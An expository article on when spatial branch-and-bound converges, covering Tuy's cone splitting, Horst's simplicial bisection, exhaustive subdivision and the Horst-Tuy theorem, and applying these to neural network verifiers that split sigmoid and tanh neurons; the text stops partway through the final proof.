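# Convergence conditions for spatial branch-and-bound, and whether splitting hidden neurons of sigmoid and tanh networks meets them

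## Proving a property of a sigmoid or tanh network by splitting and bounding

Spatial branch-and-bound finds the smallest value of a continuous function over a region, or proves that this value lies above some number. It splits the region into pieces, computes a lower bound on the function for each piece, discards the pieces whose bounds are high enough to rule them out, and splits the rest again. Ailsa Land and Alison Doig introduced branch-and-bound in 1960 for problems with whole-number variables. If each of those variables has a limited range, the splitting must stop because there are only finitely many values to try. With continuous variables it may never stop, because an interval can be halved forever. From 1964 onwards, Hoang Tuy, Reiner Horst and others worked out which ways of splitting and bounding converge to the right answer.

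Neural network verifiers, which are programs that prove a statement about every input in a set, now use spatial branch-and-bound too. Whether the method converges is hardly a question for networks built from the piecewise-linear function ReLU, but it is for networks built from the smooth functions sigmoid and tanh. For these, the question becomes harder when the verifier splits the ranges of neurons inside the network instead of the region of inputs.

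### The problem and a small example

Each neuron in a feed-forward network takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a fixed activation function to the result, which is called the neuron's pre-activation. The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), rises from 0 to 1, and tanh rises from −1 to 1. They are the same curve on different scales, because tanh z = 2σ(2z) − 1, so a result about one carries over to the other after a change of weights.

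A typical robustness property requires the classifier's score for the correct label to stay above its score for some other label when each pixel of an image may change by up to ε. The difference between the two scores is again a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, so it can serve as the network's single output f. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) treats verification as finding the smallest value of f over the permitted inputs and checking that it is above zero. Any other threshold can be handled by subtracting it from f.

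The following network is small enough to check by hand:

f(x) = tanh(tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1)), for x in [−1, 1], with the property f > 0.6.

The network has three neurons, with pre-activations p = x + 1, which runs over [0, 2], q = x − 1, which runs over [−2, 0], and v = tanh p − tanh q. The derivative of v with respect to x is tanh² q − tanh² p. For positive x, p is further from zero than q, so the derivative is negative and v falls as x increases. For negative x, by symmetry, v rises. So f peaks at about 0.909 at x = 0 and is smallest at the two ends, where it equals tanh(tanh 2), about 0.746. The property therefore holds with a margin of about 0.146. This kind of calculation isn't available for a network with thousands of neurons, so the verifier has to rely on bounds.

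### Bounding a node

A node is the subproblem defined by the intervals that the splits so far have imposed, and the root is the whole problem. For each node, the verifier computes a lower bound, a number provably no greater than the minimum of f on that node. It prunes the node, or removes it from the search, if the lower bound exceeds 0.6 or if it has shown that no input belongs to the node. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) describe the usual loop in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*. The verifier takes an unsettled node from a pool, splits it, bounds the children, and returns to the pool only the children it cannot prune. The property is proved when the pool is empty and refuted if the verifier finds an input that violates it.

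The bound that takes the least computation comes from interval arithmetic. Since tanh is increasing, tanh p lies in [0, 0.964] and tanh q in [−0.964, 0] on the whole box. Subtracting the intervals puts v in [0, 1.928], so f lies in [0, 0.959]. The lower bound at the root is therefore 0, far below the true minimum of 0.746. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic bounds the two neurons separately, even though they share the input x. For f to equal 0, p and q would both have to be zero, which would require x = −1 and x = 1 at once.

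A relaxation keeps some of that connection. It is an easier problem that contains every true solution of the node, so its minimum is a valid lower bound. The standard relaxation replaces each activation curve, on the interval [l, u] of its pre-activation, with the band between two straight lines. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes the construction for the sigmoid, which, like tanh, is convex to the left of zero and concave to the right. If the interval lies to the right of zero, the chord joining the curve's two endpoints lies below the curve and any tangent lies above it. If the interval lies to the left, these positions are reversed.

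Neuron p has the interval [0, 2], so its chord is the line 0.482p. The upper line used below is the tangent at the midpoint, as in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025).

| p | lower line (chord) | tanh p | upper line (tangent at 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.342 |
| 0.5 | 0.241 | 0.462 | 0.552 |
| 1 | 0.482 | 0.762 | 0.762 |
| 1.5 | 0.723 | 0.905 | 0.972 |
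| 2 | 0.964 | 0.964 | 1.182 |

On an interval that straddles zero, the upper line starts at the left endpoint of the curve and touches the curve again to the right of zero. The lower line starts at the right endpoint and touches the curve to the left of zero. On [−1, 2], for instance, the upper line starts at (−1, −0.762) and touches the curve near z = 0.46. No algebraic formula gives the touching point, so LeCates and Wu find it by binary search. On a lopsided interval such as [−2, 0.1], the chord stays above the curve throughout and makes a tighter upper line than the tangent, so their statement that the chord always crosses the curve when the interval straddles zero is not quite right.

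The slopes can also vary. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, take a line through the origin with any slope m and raise it by the largest value of tanh z − mz on the interval, which puts it on or above the curve. That maximum occurs at an endpoint or where the curve has slope m, at z = ±artanh √(1 − m), so a verifier needs to check at most four points. With m = 0.482 on [0, 2], the upper line is 0.482p + 0.283, parallel to the chord. A verifier can then adjust m to improve the final bound, which stays valid throughout.

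Bound propagation carries such lines through the network layer by layer. In the example, the chords under tanh p and over tanh q have the same slope, so v ≥ 0.482p − 0.482q = 0.482(p − q). Since p − q equals 2 for every x, v ≥ 0.964 and f ≥ tanh 0.964, about 0.746. This is the exact minimum, found at the root without any splitting. The bound is exact partly by luck, because the chords meet the curves only at the endpoints of their intervals and the minimum happens to lie there.

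The lower bound also depends on where the interval for v comes from. LeCates and Wu's program has a mode that needs less computation because it takes the intervals of hidden neurons from interval arithmetic and propagates lines only once, from the output. In that mode v has the interval [0, 1.928], the lower line for the last neuron is 0.497v, and v ≥ 0.964 gives only f ≥ 0.479. So the same root has a lower bound of 0, 0.479 or 0.746 depending on the bounding method, and the first two do not prove the property.

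### Two things to split

When the root bound does not prove the property, the verifier has to choose what to split. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) gives the two options in current use as splitting the input set and splitting neurons.

Input splitting divides the box of network inputs. In the example, a single split at x = 0 completes the proof, even if the verifier bounds each half with only interval arithmetic. On [0, 1], the pre-activation p lies in [1, 2] and q lies in [−1, 0], so v ≥ 0.762 and f ≥ 0.642. The other half has the same bound by symmetry, so the verifier prunes both nodes.

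Hidden-neuron splitting divides the interval of a hidden neuron's pre-activation instead. Each child node then has a split constraint, which requires the pre-activation to lie in that child's interval. Suppose p is split at 1. The child with p in [1, 2] has v ≥ 0.762, so the verifier prunes it as before. For the child with p in [0, 1], the result depends on how the verifier uses the split constraint. If it leaves q at [−2, 0], the lower bound stays at 0. If it propagates p ≤ 1 backwards to get x ≤ 0, then forwards to get q ≤ −1, the bound rises to 0.642 and the search ends.

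In this example, input splitting works at least as well as neuron splitting and is simpler. The case for splitting neurons comes from networks with many inputs. A small 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 input values, and halving each range once would produce 2^3072 boxes. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) calls input splitting inefficient for such networks and reports that splitting ReLU neurons is far more efficient.

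### Why a ReLU tree is finite

A ReLU neuron outputs max(0, z), which is a straight line on either side of a single bend at zero. If the verifier splits the pre-activation z at zero, the neuron outputs exactly 0 in one child and exactly z in the other, so the verifier doesn't have to relax that neuron or split it again in either child.

In 2021, Wang and colleagues used this to prove that their verifier is complete. Suppose N neurons have intervals that straddle zero. Each path down the tree splits each of these neurons at most once, so it has at most N splits, and the tree has at most 2^N leaves. On a leaf, the network is a linear function of the input and every split constraint is a linear inequality in the input, so minimising f there is a linear program that the verifier can solve exactly. The smallest of the leaf minima is the minimum of f, so the verifier can find it after finitely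 many splits, without taking a limit.

The proof works only if the bounds take the split constraints into account. Earlier bound propagation left these constraints out, so it could not detect an unreachable node, which is a combination of hidden-neuron intervals that no permitted input produces. Such a node may keep a poor bound even after the verifier has split every neuron. Wang and colleagues note that this made the older method incomplete unless a separate linear-programming check caught these nodes. They fix this by attaching an adjustable multiplier to each split constraint. On an unreachable node, the bound then grows without limit as the multipliers grow, so the verifier can discard the node.

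The theorem guarantees that a ReLU verifier will stop if it has enough time, but it gives little information about running time. A tree with 2^N leaves is too large to search for even a few hundred neurons, and Wang and colleagues observe that in most real cases their verifier either finishes or runs out of time before it has split every neuron.

The argument fails for tanh at the first step, because the curve is not straight on any interval. Its second derivative, −2 tanh z (1 − tanh² z), is zero only at z = 0. Splitting p at 1 reduces the largest distance between the curve and its chord from 0.283 on [0, 2] to 0.082 on [0, 1] and 0.043 on [1, 2]. On an interval of width w, this distance is at most about 0.096w², so it shrinks quickly with further splits but never reaches zero. There is also no natural place to split. Shi and colleagues, whose verifier handles sigmoid and tanh among other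 functions, look up a branching point for each interval in a precomputed table. A verifier can split the same tanh neuron any number of times, so its tree can grow without end.

### Ending, converging and stalling

A run on a true property may end, as it does in the example after one input split. Otherwise it continues forever, in one of two different ways.

Splitting and bounding never finishes if the property f > 0.6 is replaced by f ≥ tanh(tanh 2), which is true but leaves no margin because tanh(tanh 2) is the minimum of f. Repeatedly halving the input interval and bounding f by interval arithmetic gives the piece that touches x = 1 a lower bound of 0.642 at width 1, 0.719 at width 1/2, 0.736 at width 1/4 and 0.742 at width 1/8. These bounds converge to tanh(tanh 2) ≈ 0.746 but never reach it, so one piece at each end of the interval remains unproved at every stage.

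With convergent bounds, this problem arises only when the threshold equals the minimum. If the minimum is above the threshold, the lower bounds eventually pass the threshold, and if it is below, sampling ever smaller pieces eventually finds a violation. Deciding ties exactly is difficult. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023), Isac, Zohar and colleagues wrote that they knew of no algorithm guaranteed to terminate with a correct answer on smooth networks. They proved that a decision procedure exists for a family of networks including sigmoid and tanh, with queries more general than a single threshold, if and only if an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers with addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function. Alfred Tarski asked in the 1950s whether such an algorithm exists, and Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie showed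 that it does if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory holds. In practice, a small tolerance avoids the difficulty. For example, the algorithm of Wang and colleagues also stops once its lower and upper bounds are close enough.

A stall is worse, because no tolerance fixes it. In a stall, the verifier runs forever and can never prune the descendants of some node, even though the property holds with a positive margin. This happens if the running example has a second input y that f ignores, and the verifier only halves the range of y. The pieces become arbitrarily thin, but each still contains the full interval [−1, 1] for x, so interval arithmetic returns a lower bound of 0 on every piece, although the true minimum on each is 0.746.

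Spatial branch-and-bound normally excludes this by requiring pieces to shrink in every direction. For example, the convergence result in *A graphical framework for global optimization of mixed-integer nonlinear programs* (2024) assumes boxes whose diagonals tend to zero along every infinite branch. A verifier that splits hidden neurons does not cut the input box directly, so it does not automatically meet that requirement. A user also cannot tell from the outside whether a run is converging slowly or has stalled, since in both cases nodes remain in the pool at the time limit.

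## 1964–1980: cone splitting, its counterexample, and longest-edge bisection

The question of whether a run must end arose with one of the earliest algorithms of this kind. Hoang Tuy, then at Hanoi University, published it in a four-page paper, *Concave programming with linear constraints* (1964). The problem is to minimise a concave function, whose graph never dips below the straight line between any two of its points, over a polytope, which is a bounded region with flat sides. Hansen, Jaumard and colleagues recall in *Best Simplicial and Double-Simplicial Bounds for Concave Minimization* (1996) that such a function reaches its minimum at a corner of the polytope. Checking every corner would therefore solve the problem, but a cube in n dimensions has 2^n corners, and a corner can be better than all its neighbours without being the best. The problem is NP-hard even for a concave quadratic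 function on a cube.

According to Konno's *Maximization of a Convex Quadratic Function under Linear Constraints* (1974), Tuy's paper contained two algorithms. One only added cutting planes, and the other enumerated pieces of the polytope. Early numerical experiments with plain cutting planes were discouraging, so researchers turned to enumeration.

### How cone splitting works

Suppose we want to minimise f(x, y) = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)² on the quadrilateral with corners (0, 0), (3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 3). This means finding a point farthest from (1, 1). The value of f is −2 at (0, 0) and (2, 2), and −5 at the other two corners. A local search from (0, 0) can move to (3, 0), where it stops because both neighbouring corners have the higher value −2. The algorithm must now find a point where f is below −5 or prove that there is none. The steps below follow the modern form of the algorithm in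 Kuno and Ishihama (2013), *A Convergent Conical Algorithm with ω-Bisection for Concave Minimization*.

The algorithm places a cone at a corner of the polytope where f is above −5, with the cone's edges along the polytope's edges. Here the corner is (0, 0), and the cone is the quarter-plane where x and y are both at least 0, which contains the whole quadrilateral. In n dimensions the cone has n edges.

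To place the cut, the algorithm follows each edge of the cone outwards for as long as f stays at −5 or above, which leads to the points (3, 0) and (0, 3). Because f is concave, the region where f is at least −5 is convex, and here it is a disc of radius √5 around (1, 1). The disc contains (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3), so it also contains the triangle between them, and f is at least −5 throughout the triangle. The cut is the line x + y = 3, which separates the triangle from the rest of the cone.

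A linear program then maximises (x + y)/3 over the part of the polytope inside the cone, to check whether any of it lies beyond the cut. If the maximum were at most 1, that whole part would lie in the triangle and the algorithm could discard the cone. The maximum is 4/3, at the point (2, 2). If f were below −5 there, the local search could restart from that better point, but f(2, 2) is −2, so the cone stays unsettled.

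The algorithm therefore splits the cone along the direction of the linear program's solution, which later papers write as ω. The new ray leaves the disc at about (2.58, 2.58), well beyond the old cut. The lower of the two new cones has edges through (3, 0) and (2.58, 2.58), and its cut is the line 0.333x + 0.054y = 1. The left-hand side is 1 at (3, 0) and 0.775 at (2, 2), so no feasible point in this cone lies beyond its cut. The upper cone is a mirror image, so the algorithm discards both, which proves the minimum is −5.

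In n dimensions, ω is a weighted sum of the cone's n edge directions. The algorithm forms one child cone for each edge with a positive weight by replacing that edge with ω. Choosing this direction requires no extra computation, since the algorithm already has to solve the linear program. It also puts the new ray where the polytope extends farthest beyond the cut.

### Zwart's counterexample

*Nonlinear Programming* (Zwart, 1973) gave counterexamples to Tuy's algorithm and to Ritter's algorithm for maximising a quadratic function. Tuy's algorithm can cycle, returning to a cone it has already split and repeating the same steps forever.

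The version described above cannot cycle. Its linear program is restricted to points inside the cone, so ω lies inside too, and each child is strictly smaller than its parent. A cycle requires a split direction outside the cone, which is possible if the linear program ranges over the whole polytope. Replacing an edge with such a direction can produce a child that extends beyond its parent. In the plane, for example, replacing the edge nearest to ω produces a child that contains the parent.

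More than two decades after Zwart, *On Tuy's 1964 Cone Splitting Algorithm for Concave Minimization* (1997) showed that the algorithm always finds an optimal solution, even when it cycles. The same is true of Gallo's variant, which splits a cone into fewer subcones and can also cycle. This is useful to someone who only wants a good solution, but it would not help a verifier. A cycling run may already have found the best corner, yet it never discards the remaining cones, so it never proves that the corner is best. The paper also discusses how to modify both algorithms so that they stop.

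In the early 1970s, Bali and Zwart separately modified the algorithm but kept the split along ω. Jacobsen's *Convergence of a Tuy-type algorithm for concave minimization* (1981) gave a convergence argument for one modification, in which the limit of a sequence of polytopes contains the feasible region. Kuno and Ishihama still describe convergence under splitting along ω as an open question until proofs appeared in 1998 and 1999. Meanwhile, other researchers took the simpler approach of choosing splits that guaranteed convergence whatever the linear program returned.

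### Horst's simplices

In 1976 Reiner Horst proposed an algorithm that divides the region into simplices instead of cones. Segments, triangles and tetrahedra are simplices of one, two and three dimensions, and an m-dimensional simplex has m + 1 corners. Horst stated the problem as maximising a convex function, which is equivalent to minimising its negative, a concave function.

For a concave f, the lower bound comes from the linear function that equals f at every corner of the simplex. Because f is concave, this function is at or below f throughout the simplex, so minimising it with a linear program over the part of the polytope inside the simplex gives a valid bound. If the bound is too low to discard the simplex, Horst's rule cuts the simplex in two at the midpoint of its longest edge.

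The rule ignores the linear program's solution, but it makes the bound easy to control. For the quadratic f in the example above, the difference between f and the linear function is at most half the square of the simplex's diameter, which is the length of its longest edge. The minimum of f is −5, so bisecting until the simplices have diameters below √0.2, or about 0.447, is enough to prove that f stays above −5.1.

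Horst's convergence proof contained a flaw. Kuno and Ishihama (2015), in *A generalization of ω-subdivision ensuring convergence of the simplicial algorithm*, credit Nguyen Van Thoai and Tuy with finding and repairing it, and with introducing exhaustiveness as a sufficient condition for convergence. A subdivision is exhaustive if every nested sequence (an infinite chain of pieces, each produced by splitting the one before) shrinks to a single point. The condition depends only on the geometry of the pieces, so one can check it without knowing anything about f.

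Thoai and Tuy (1980), in *Convergent Algorithms for Minimizing a Concave Function*, also combined Tuy's cuts with branch-and-bound. Hansen and colleagues call the result the first conical branch-and-bound method. When a cut fails to eliminate a cone, the method moves the cutting plane outwards, parallel to itself, until it just touches the far side of the part of the polytope inside the cone. The plane and the cone then form a simplex containing that part, and the smallest value of f at the simplex's corners is a lower bound on f there.

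In the example, the line x + y = 3 moves out to x + y = 4. The triangle's corners are then (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), and f is −10 at the last two, so the lower bound is −10. After the split along (2, 2), neither cut has to move, and the bound in both cones is −5. The 1964 test gave only a yes or no for each cone, whereas these bounds also measure how far an unsettled cone is from being settled.

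### Why longest-edge bisection is exhaustive

The proof is shortest for boxes. Let L be the length of the longest edge of an n-dimensional box, and suppose that each split halves the longest edge of the current piece. No split lengthens an edge, so no edge is ever longer than L. As long as some edge is longer than L/2, the next split therefore reduces one such edge length to at most L/2. The box has only n edge lengths, so after at most n splits every edge is at most L/2.

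The same argument applies to the smaller box, so after kn splits every edge is at most L/2^k and the diagonal is at most √n · L/2^k. The diagonal therefore tends to zero along every nested sequence of boxes, so longest-edge bisection is exhaustive.

Simplices need more care, because cutting a simplex creates new edges that may be almost as long as the old ones. In *A proof of convergence and an error bound*, Kearfott (1978) proved that after p longest-edge bisections of an m-dimensional simplex, the diameter is at most (√3/2)^⌊p/m⌋ times the original, where ⌊p/m⌋ is p/m rounded down.

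The factor √3/2, about 0.866, is the height of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1. In any triangle with longest edge c and other edges a and b, the segment from the midpoint of c to the opposite corner has squared length a²/2 + b²/2 − c²/4. This is at most 3c²/4, because neither a nor b exceeds c. So if the simplex starts with diameter d, each bisection adds a corner whose distance from every other corner is at most (√3/2)d.

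Kearfott's bound then follows by counting corners. While the diameter is above 0.866d, the longest edge joins two of the original corners, and the next bisection replaces one of them. After m such bisections only one original corner is left, so no edge longer than 0.866d can remain.

This guarantee is weaker than the one for boxes. While n splits are enough to halve every edge of a box, it takes 5m bisections to guarantee halving a simplex's diameter, since 0.866^4 is 0.56 and 0.866^5 is 0.49. Both results describe a single path down the tree, and the number of pieces can still grow exponentially with the dimension.

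### Two ways to lose exhaustiveness

A splitting rule can fail by never cutting one coordinate, as in the earlier example where the verifier halved only the range of an input that f ignores. The nested boxes then shrink to a segment instead of a point. Longest-edge bisection prevents this because an uncut edge eventually becomes the longest and is then cut.

The other failure can happen even in one dimension, where the rule cannot skip a coordinate. For example, starting from an interval of length 1, the rule cuts pieces of length 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on from the same end.

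| Cut | Length removed | Length left | Share of the interval removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 9/16 | 1/10 |
| 4 | 1/32 | 17/32 | 1/18 |

The removed pieces add up to 1/2, so the remaining interval never becomes shorter than 1/2, although the rule cuts it infinitely often.

This can stall a proof about the network from the previous section, f(x) = tanh(tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1)) on [−1, 1]. The property f > 0.7 holds with a margin of 0.046, but a verifier that bounds each piece by interval arithmetic can't prove it by cutting pieces of length 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on from the left end of the interval. The remaining piece always contains [0, 1], and the lower bound on any interval that contains [0, 1] is at most 0.642, so the verifier can never prune that piece. If it cuts at midpoints instead, it finishes after three splits, because the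 lower bound is 0.841 on [0, 1/2] and 0.719 on [1/2, 1], and the other half of the interval is symmetric.

The remedy is to fix a minimum split fraction λ, between 0 and 1/2, in advance. Every cut must then leave at least a fraction λ of the edge on each side, so after k cuts an interval is at most (1 − λ)^k times its original length. With λ = 0.1, 22 cuts reduce it to less than a tenth of that length.

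For boxes, a minimum split fraction λ also allows more freedom in choosing which coordinate to cut. If every path down the tree cuts each coordinate at least once in every q splits, all edges are at most (1 − λ)^k L after kq splits. The other cuts can be arbitrary.

Longest-edge splitting of simplices stays exhaustive with any fixed λ. *On the Exhaustivity of Simplicial Partitioning* (Dickinson, 2012) credits this result to Horst. The corner-counting argument above still works, with √(1 − λ(1 − λ)) in place of √3/2. For λ = 0.1 the factor is 0.954, so the guaranteed shrinkage is much slower than with midpoint cuts.

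Without a fixed λ, even frequent longest-edge bisection does not guarantee that the diameter shrinks to zero. Dickinson starts with an equilateral triangle of side 1, cuts one edge very close to an end, and keeps the thin piece. This sliver has two long edges of nearly equal length. The next cut bisects the longer one, but Dickinson follows the piece that contains the other long edge, so the diameter hardly falls. The two kinds of cut then alternate, and the fraction in the off-centre cuts falls from 1/8 to 1/16, 1/32 and so on. Every second cut is a longest-edge bisection, yet the diameter never falls below 0.57. Dickinson notes that published papers had overlooked this possibility.

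### Occasional longest-edge cuts

Pure longest-edge bisection does not allow the algorithm to choose which edge to cut. Many practical algorithms choose most edges by a heuristic suited to the problem and cut the longest edge every so often as a safeguard. Dickinson shows that the diameters need not tend to zero under this scheme, although published articles had stated that they must.

The simplest counterexample is an equilateral triangle with corners t, u and v and sides of length 1, where every third cut is a safeguard. The two free cuts divide the side uv, which produces three thinner triangles that all reach from t to that side. The safeguard may then cut any edge. At most two triangles share an edge, so at least one of the three remains uncut, and the next two free cuts divide that one in the same way. After any number of rounds, some triangle still reaches from t to uv, a distance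 of at least 0.866.

Boxes have the same weakness. Two vertical cuts can divide a tall box into three strips of full height, and one horizontal cut then shortens only one of them. Occasional longest-edge cuts in the tree therefore do not guarantee exhaustiveness, because a nested sequence of boxes can avoid them.

In the triangle example the free cuts fall on ever shorter edges, but banning cuts to short edges does not on its own guarantee that the diameters shrink to zero. Dickinson takes a triangle with corners u, v and w and sides of length 1, and repeatedly moves v halfway towards u, then halfway towards w. The bisected edges have lengths 1, 0.866, 0.661, 0.696 and so on, tending to 2/3 and never falling below 0.65. No cut bisects the edge uw, so the triangles flatten onto it and keep a diameter of 1.

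Combining the ban with the safeguard can also fail. In a tetrahedron with edges of length 1, Dickinson alternates free cuts on edges longer than 0.65 with the safeguard's midpoint cuts on edges of length 1, the longest in the partition. Each free cut produces two tetrahedra that share an edge of length 1. The safeguard then cuts that edge in only one of them, and the nested sequence continues in the other, so its diameter stays at 1. A variant that divides the tetrahedron from its centre instead of cutting an edge fails in the same way.

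This also suggests a repair: the safeguard should cut every simplex that contains the chosen edge. Dickinson proves that the subdivision is then exhaustive if, for some fixed η > 0 and λ > 0, each free cut falls on an edge at least η times as long as the current longest edge, and every cut leaves at least a fraction λ of the edge on each side. Every new edge is then at most ρ times as long as the current diameter, where ρ = √(1 − λ(1 − λ)η²) < 1. Only finitely many edges are longer than that, no new ones appear, and each safeguard step removes one. They are all gone after finitely many steps, and the argument repeats with a smaller diameter.

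For a triangle with midpoint cuts, η = 1 and a safeguard at every second step, the resulting bound on the number of steps needed to halve the diameter is 3^32, or about 1.9 × 10^15. Dickinson uses the bound only to prove that the number of steps is finite and does not claim it is tight.

One of the algorithms that relied on the false claim tests whether a symmetric matrix A is copositive, meaning that xᵀAx is at least 0 for every vector x without negative entries. The test only needs to cover those vectors whose entries add up to 1, which form a simplex. On any smaller simplex inside it, the smallest value of uᵀAv over all pairs of corners, including u = v, is a lower bound for xᵀAx, because x is a weighted average of the corners. In 2008, Stefan Bundfuss and Mirjam Dür proposed cutting edges with uᵀAv < 0, because these edges prevent a proof, and adding an occasional longest-edge cut.

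Dickinson shows that the repaired safeguard makes this algorithm finish whenever the minimum μ of xᵀAx on the starting simplex is positive, even if the free cuts are not restricted relative to the longest edge. If an edge joins u and v and uᵀAv is negative, then (u − v)ᵀA(u − v) is greater than uᵀAu + vᵀAv, which is at least 2μ. The edge must therefore be longer than √(2μ/‖A‖), where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. Dickinson proves that the algorithm cannot keep cutting edges longer than a fixed length forever, so eventually no edges with a negative product remain. The algorithm's proof is then complete, even if some simplices are still large.

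## 1986–1990: the convergence theorem of Horst and Tuy

Exhaustive subdivision guarantees only that the pieces shrink. A search can still fail to converge if its bounds stay loose on small pieces, or if it keeps splitting one part of the region and neglects the rest. *Branch-and-Bound Methods*, a 1970 article in *Operations Research*, had already given fairly abstract convergence conditions for procedures that never stop. In 1986 Horst described a general class of algorithms for continuous problems, with separate conditions on how they split, bound and select nodes. *Convergence and restart in branch-and-bound algorithms for global optimization* (Tuy and Horst, 1988) applied the theory to concave minimisation and to differences of convex functions. Later papers quote the version in *Branch and Bound*, a chapter of Horst and Tuy's 1990 book *Global Optimization*.

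### The general algorithm

The task is to find μ, the smallest value of a continuous function f on a closed set D inside a box. In robustness verification, D is the whole box, because every point in the box is a permitted input. In other problems, constraints may exclude part of it.

The algorithm keeps a list of open nodes, which it has neither pruned nor split. Each node M has a lower bound β(M), which is no greater than f at any point of D in M. At step k, βₖ is the smallest lower bound among the open nodes, and αₖ is the smallest value of f that the algorithm has found at a point of D. Each step has four parts:

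1. Prune every node with β(M) ≥ αₖ, and every node shown to contain no point of D. If no node is left, stop.
2. Select one or more open nodes.
3. Split each selected node into finitely many children. As in the definition of a partition given by Raber (1999), in *Nonconvex All-Quadratic Global Optimization Problems*, the children must cover the node and may overlap only at their boundaries.
4. Compute a lower bound for each child and evaluate f at a point of D in it, if the algorithm can find one. If the child's bound is below its parent's, use the parent's bound, which is also valid for the child.

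Part 4 makes the bounds monotone, meaning that a child's bound is never lower than its parent's. So βₖ never falls, αₖ never rises, and βₖ ≤ μ ≤ αₖ at every step. If the algorithm stops, either αₖ equals μ or D is empty. If it runs forever, the question is whether βₖ and αₖ both converge to μ.

Most of this section uses the example f(x) = x − 1.2x² on [0, 1]. The function rises from 0 to about 0.208, then falls to its minimum, −0.2, at x = 1. Interval arithmetic combines the smallest x with the largest x², so the lower bound on [a, b] is a − 1.2b². Suppose the algorithm always halves the open node with the smallest lower bound and evaluates f at the midpoint of every node.

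| Splits | Node just split | βₖ | αₖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −1.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | [0, 1] | −0.7 | 0.075 |
| 2 | [1/2, 1] | −0.45 | −0.044 |
| 3 | [3/4, 1] | −0.325 | −0.117 |
| 4 | [7/8, 1] | −0.3 | −0.157 |
| 5 | [0, 1/2] | −0.263 | −0.157 |
| 6 | [15/16, 1] | −0.231 | −0.178 |

The two bounds converge to −0.2 from either side but never become equal, because the node [1 − h, 1] has the lower bound −0.2 − h, and h is always positive.

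### The definitions

Let M₁ ⊇ M₂ ⊇ M₃ ⊇ … be a nested sequence of nodes, each a child of the one before, and let δ(M) be the diameter of M.

A subdivision is *exhaustive* if δ(Mⱼ) → 0 along every nested sequence of nodes. The nodes in each such sequence then have exactly one point in common, x̄.

Bounding is *strongly consistent* if β(Mⱼ) → f(x̄) along every nested sequence that shrinks to a point x̄ of D. This is the definition from Wechsung and Barton's *Global optimization of bounded factorable functions with discontinuities* (2014), specialised to continuous f. The book's own definition also covers sequences that shrink to a larger set, for which the bounds must converge to the minimum of f over the points of D in that set. The narrower definition keeps the condition on bounding separate from the condition on splitting.

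Bounding is *consistent* if αₖ − β(Mⱼ) → 0 along every nested sequence, where k is the step at which the algorithm splits Mⱼ. *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (2022) quotes this definition from the book, along with the condition that the algorithm can always split an unpruned node further.

Strong consistency concerns only lower bounds, while consistency also requires the algorithm to find good points. The two differ for the function f that equals 0 at x = 1/3 and 1 elsewhere on [0, 1]. An algorithm that bisects intervals and evaluates midpoints never evaluates f at 1/3, even if every lower bound is exact. Along the nested sequence of intervals that shrinks to 1/3, the lower bound is therefore 0 while αₖ stays at 1. Wechsung and Barton, who allow discontinuous functions, exclude such cases by assuming that f is close to its minimum throughout a small cone of points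 next to some minimiser.

If f is continuous and D is the whole box, exhaustive splitting and strong consistency imply consistency. Suppose the algorithm has evaluated f at a point yⱼ of Mⱼ. Since it did not prune Mⱼ, β(Mⱼ) < αₖ ≤ f(yⱼ). Both β(Mⱼ) and f(yⱼ) converge to f(x̄), so αₖ does too, and αₖ − β(Mⱼ) converges to 0.

Node selection is *bound-improving* if, whenever the algorithm runs forever, it infinitely often splits an open node whose lower bound equals βₖ. Splitting the open node with the smallest lower bound at every step satisfies this condition, and so does splitting it only at every hundredth step.

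The last condition matters only if a node may contain no point of D. *Deletion by infeasibility*, the removal of nodes shown to contain no point of D, is *certain in the limit* if every nested sequence of nodes that shrinks to a point x̄ has x̄ in D. Horst introduced this condition in a 1988 paper about nodes whose feasibility is unknown. The algorithm may need many splits to recognise that a node contains no point of D, as long as no infinite nested sequence shrinks to a point outside D.

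If D is the set of points where a continuous function g is at most 0, the condition is met when the lower bounds on g converge to g(x̄) along any nested sequence of nodes that shrinks to a point x̄. If g(x̄) > 0, these bounds eventually become positive, so the algorithm deletes the node and the sequence ends. *A graphical framework for global optimization of mixed-integer nonlinear programs* proves a version of this for its own relaxation, which becomes empty after finitely many splits whenever the limit point violates the constraint.

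An exhaustive search therefore stops if D is empty, because an infinite run would contain a nested sequence with a limit point in D. *Index Branch-and-Bound Algorithm for Global Optimization with Multiextremal Constraints* (2011) proves that an algorithm for one-variable problems also detects infeasibility after a finite number of iterations.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose the subdivision is exhaustive, the lower bounds are strongly consistent, the selection is bound-improving, and deletion by infeasibility is certain in the limit. If the algorithm runs forever, then βₖ → μ. If it also evaluates f at a point of D in every node, then αₖ → μ. Wechsung and Barton restate Horst's result with the same four hypotheses.

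The first step is to find a nested sequence of nodes. Because the selection is bound-improving, the algorithm splits infinitely many critical nodes, meaning nodes whose lower bound equals βₖ when they are split. The root has only finitely many children, so at least one child has infinitely many critical descendants. The same argument applies to that child, and repeating it gives a nested sequence M₁ ⊇ M₂ ⊇ … in which every node has infinitely many critical descendants.

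Exhaustiveness makes the nodes in this sequence shrink to a point x̄. Because deletion by infeasibility is certain in the limit, x̄ is in D, so f(x̄) ≥ μ. Strong consistency then implies that the lower bounds β(Mⱼ) converge to f(x̄).

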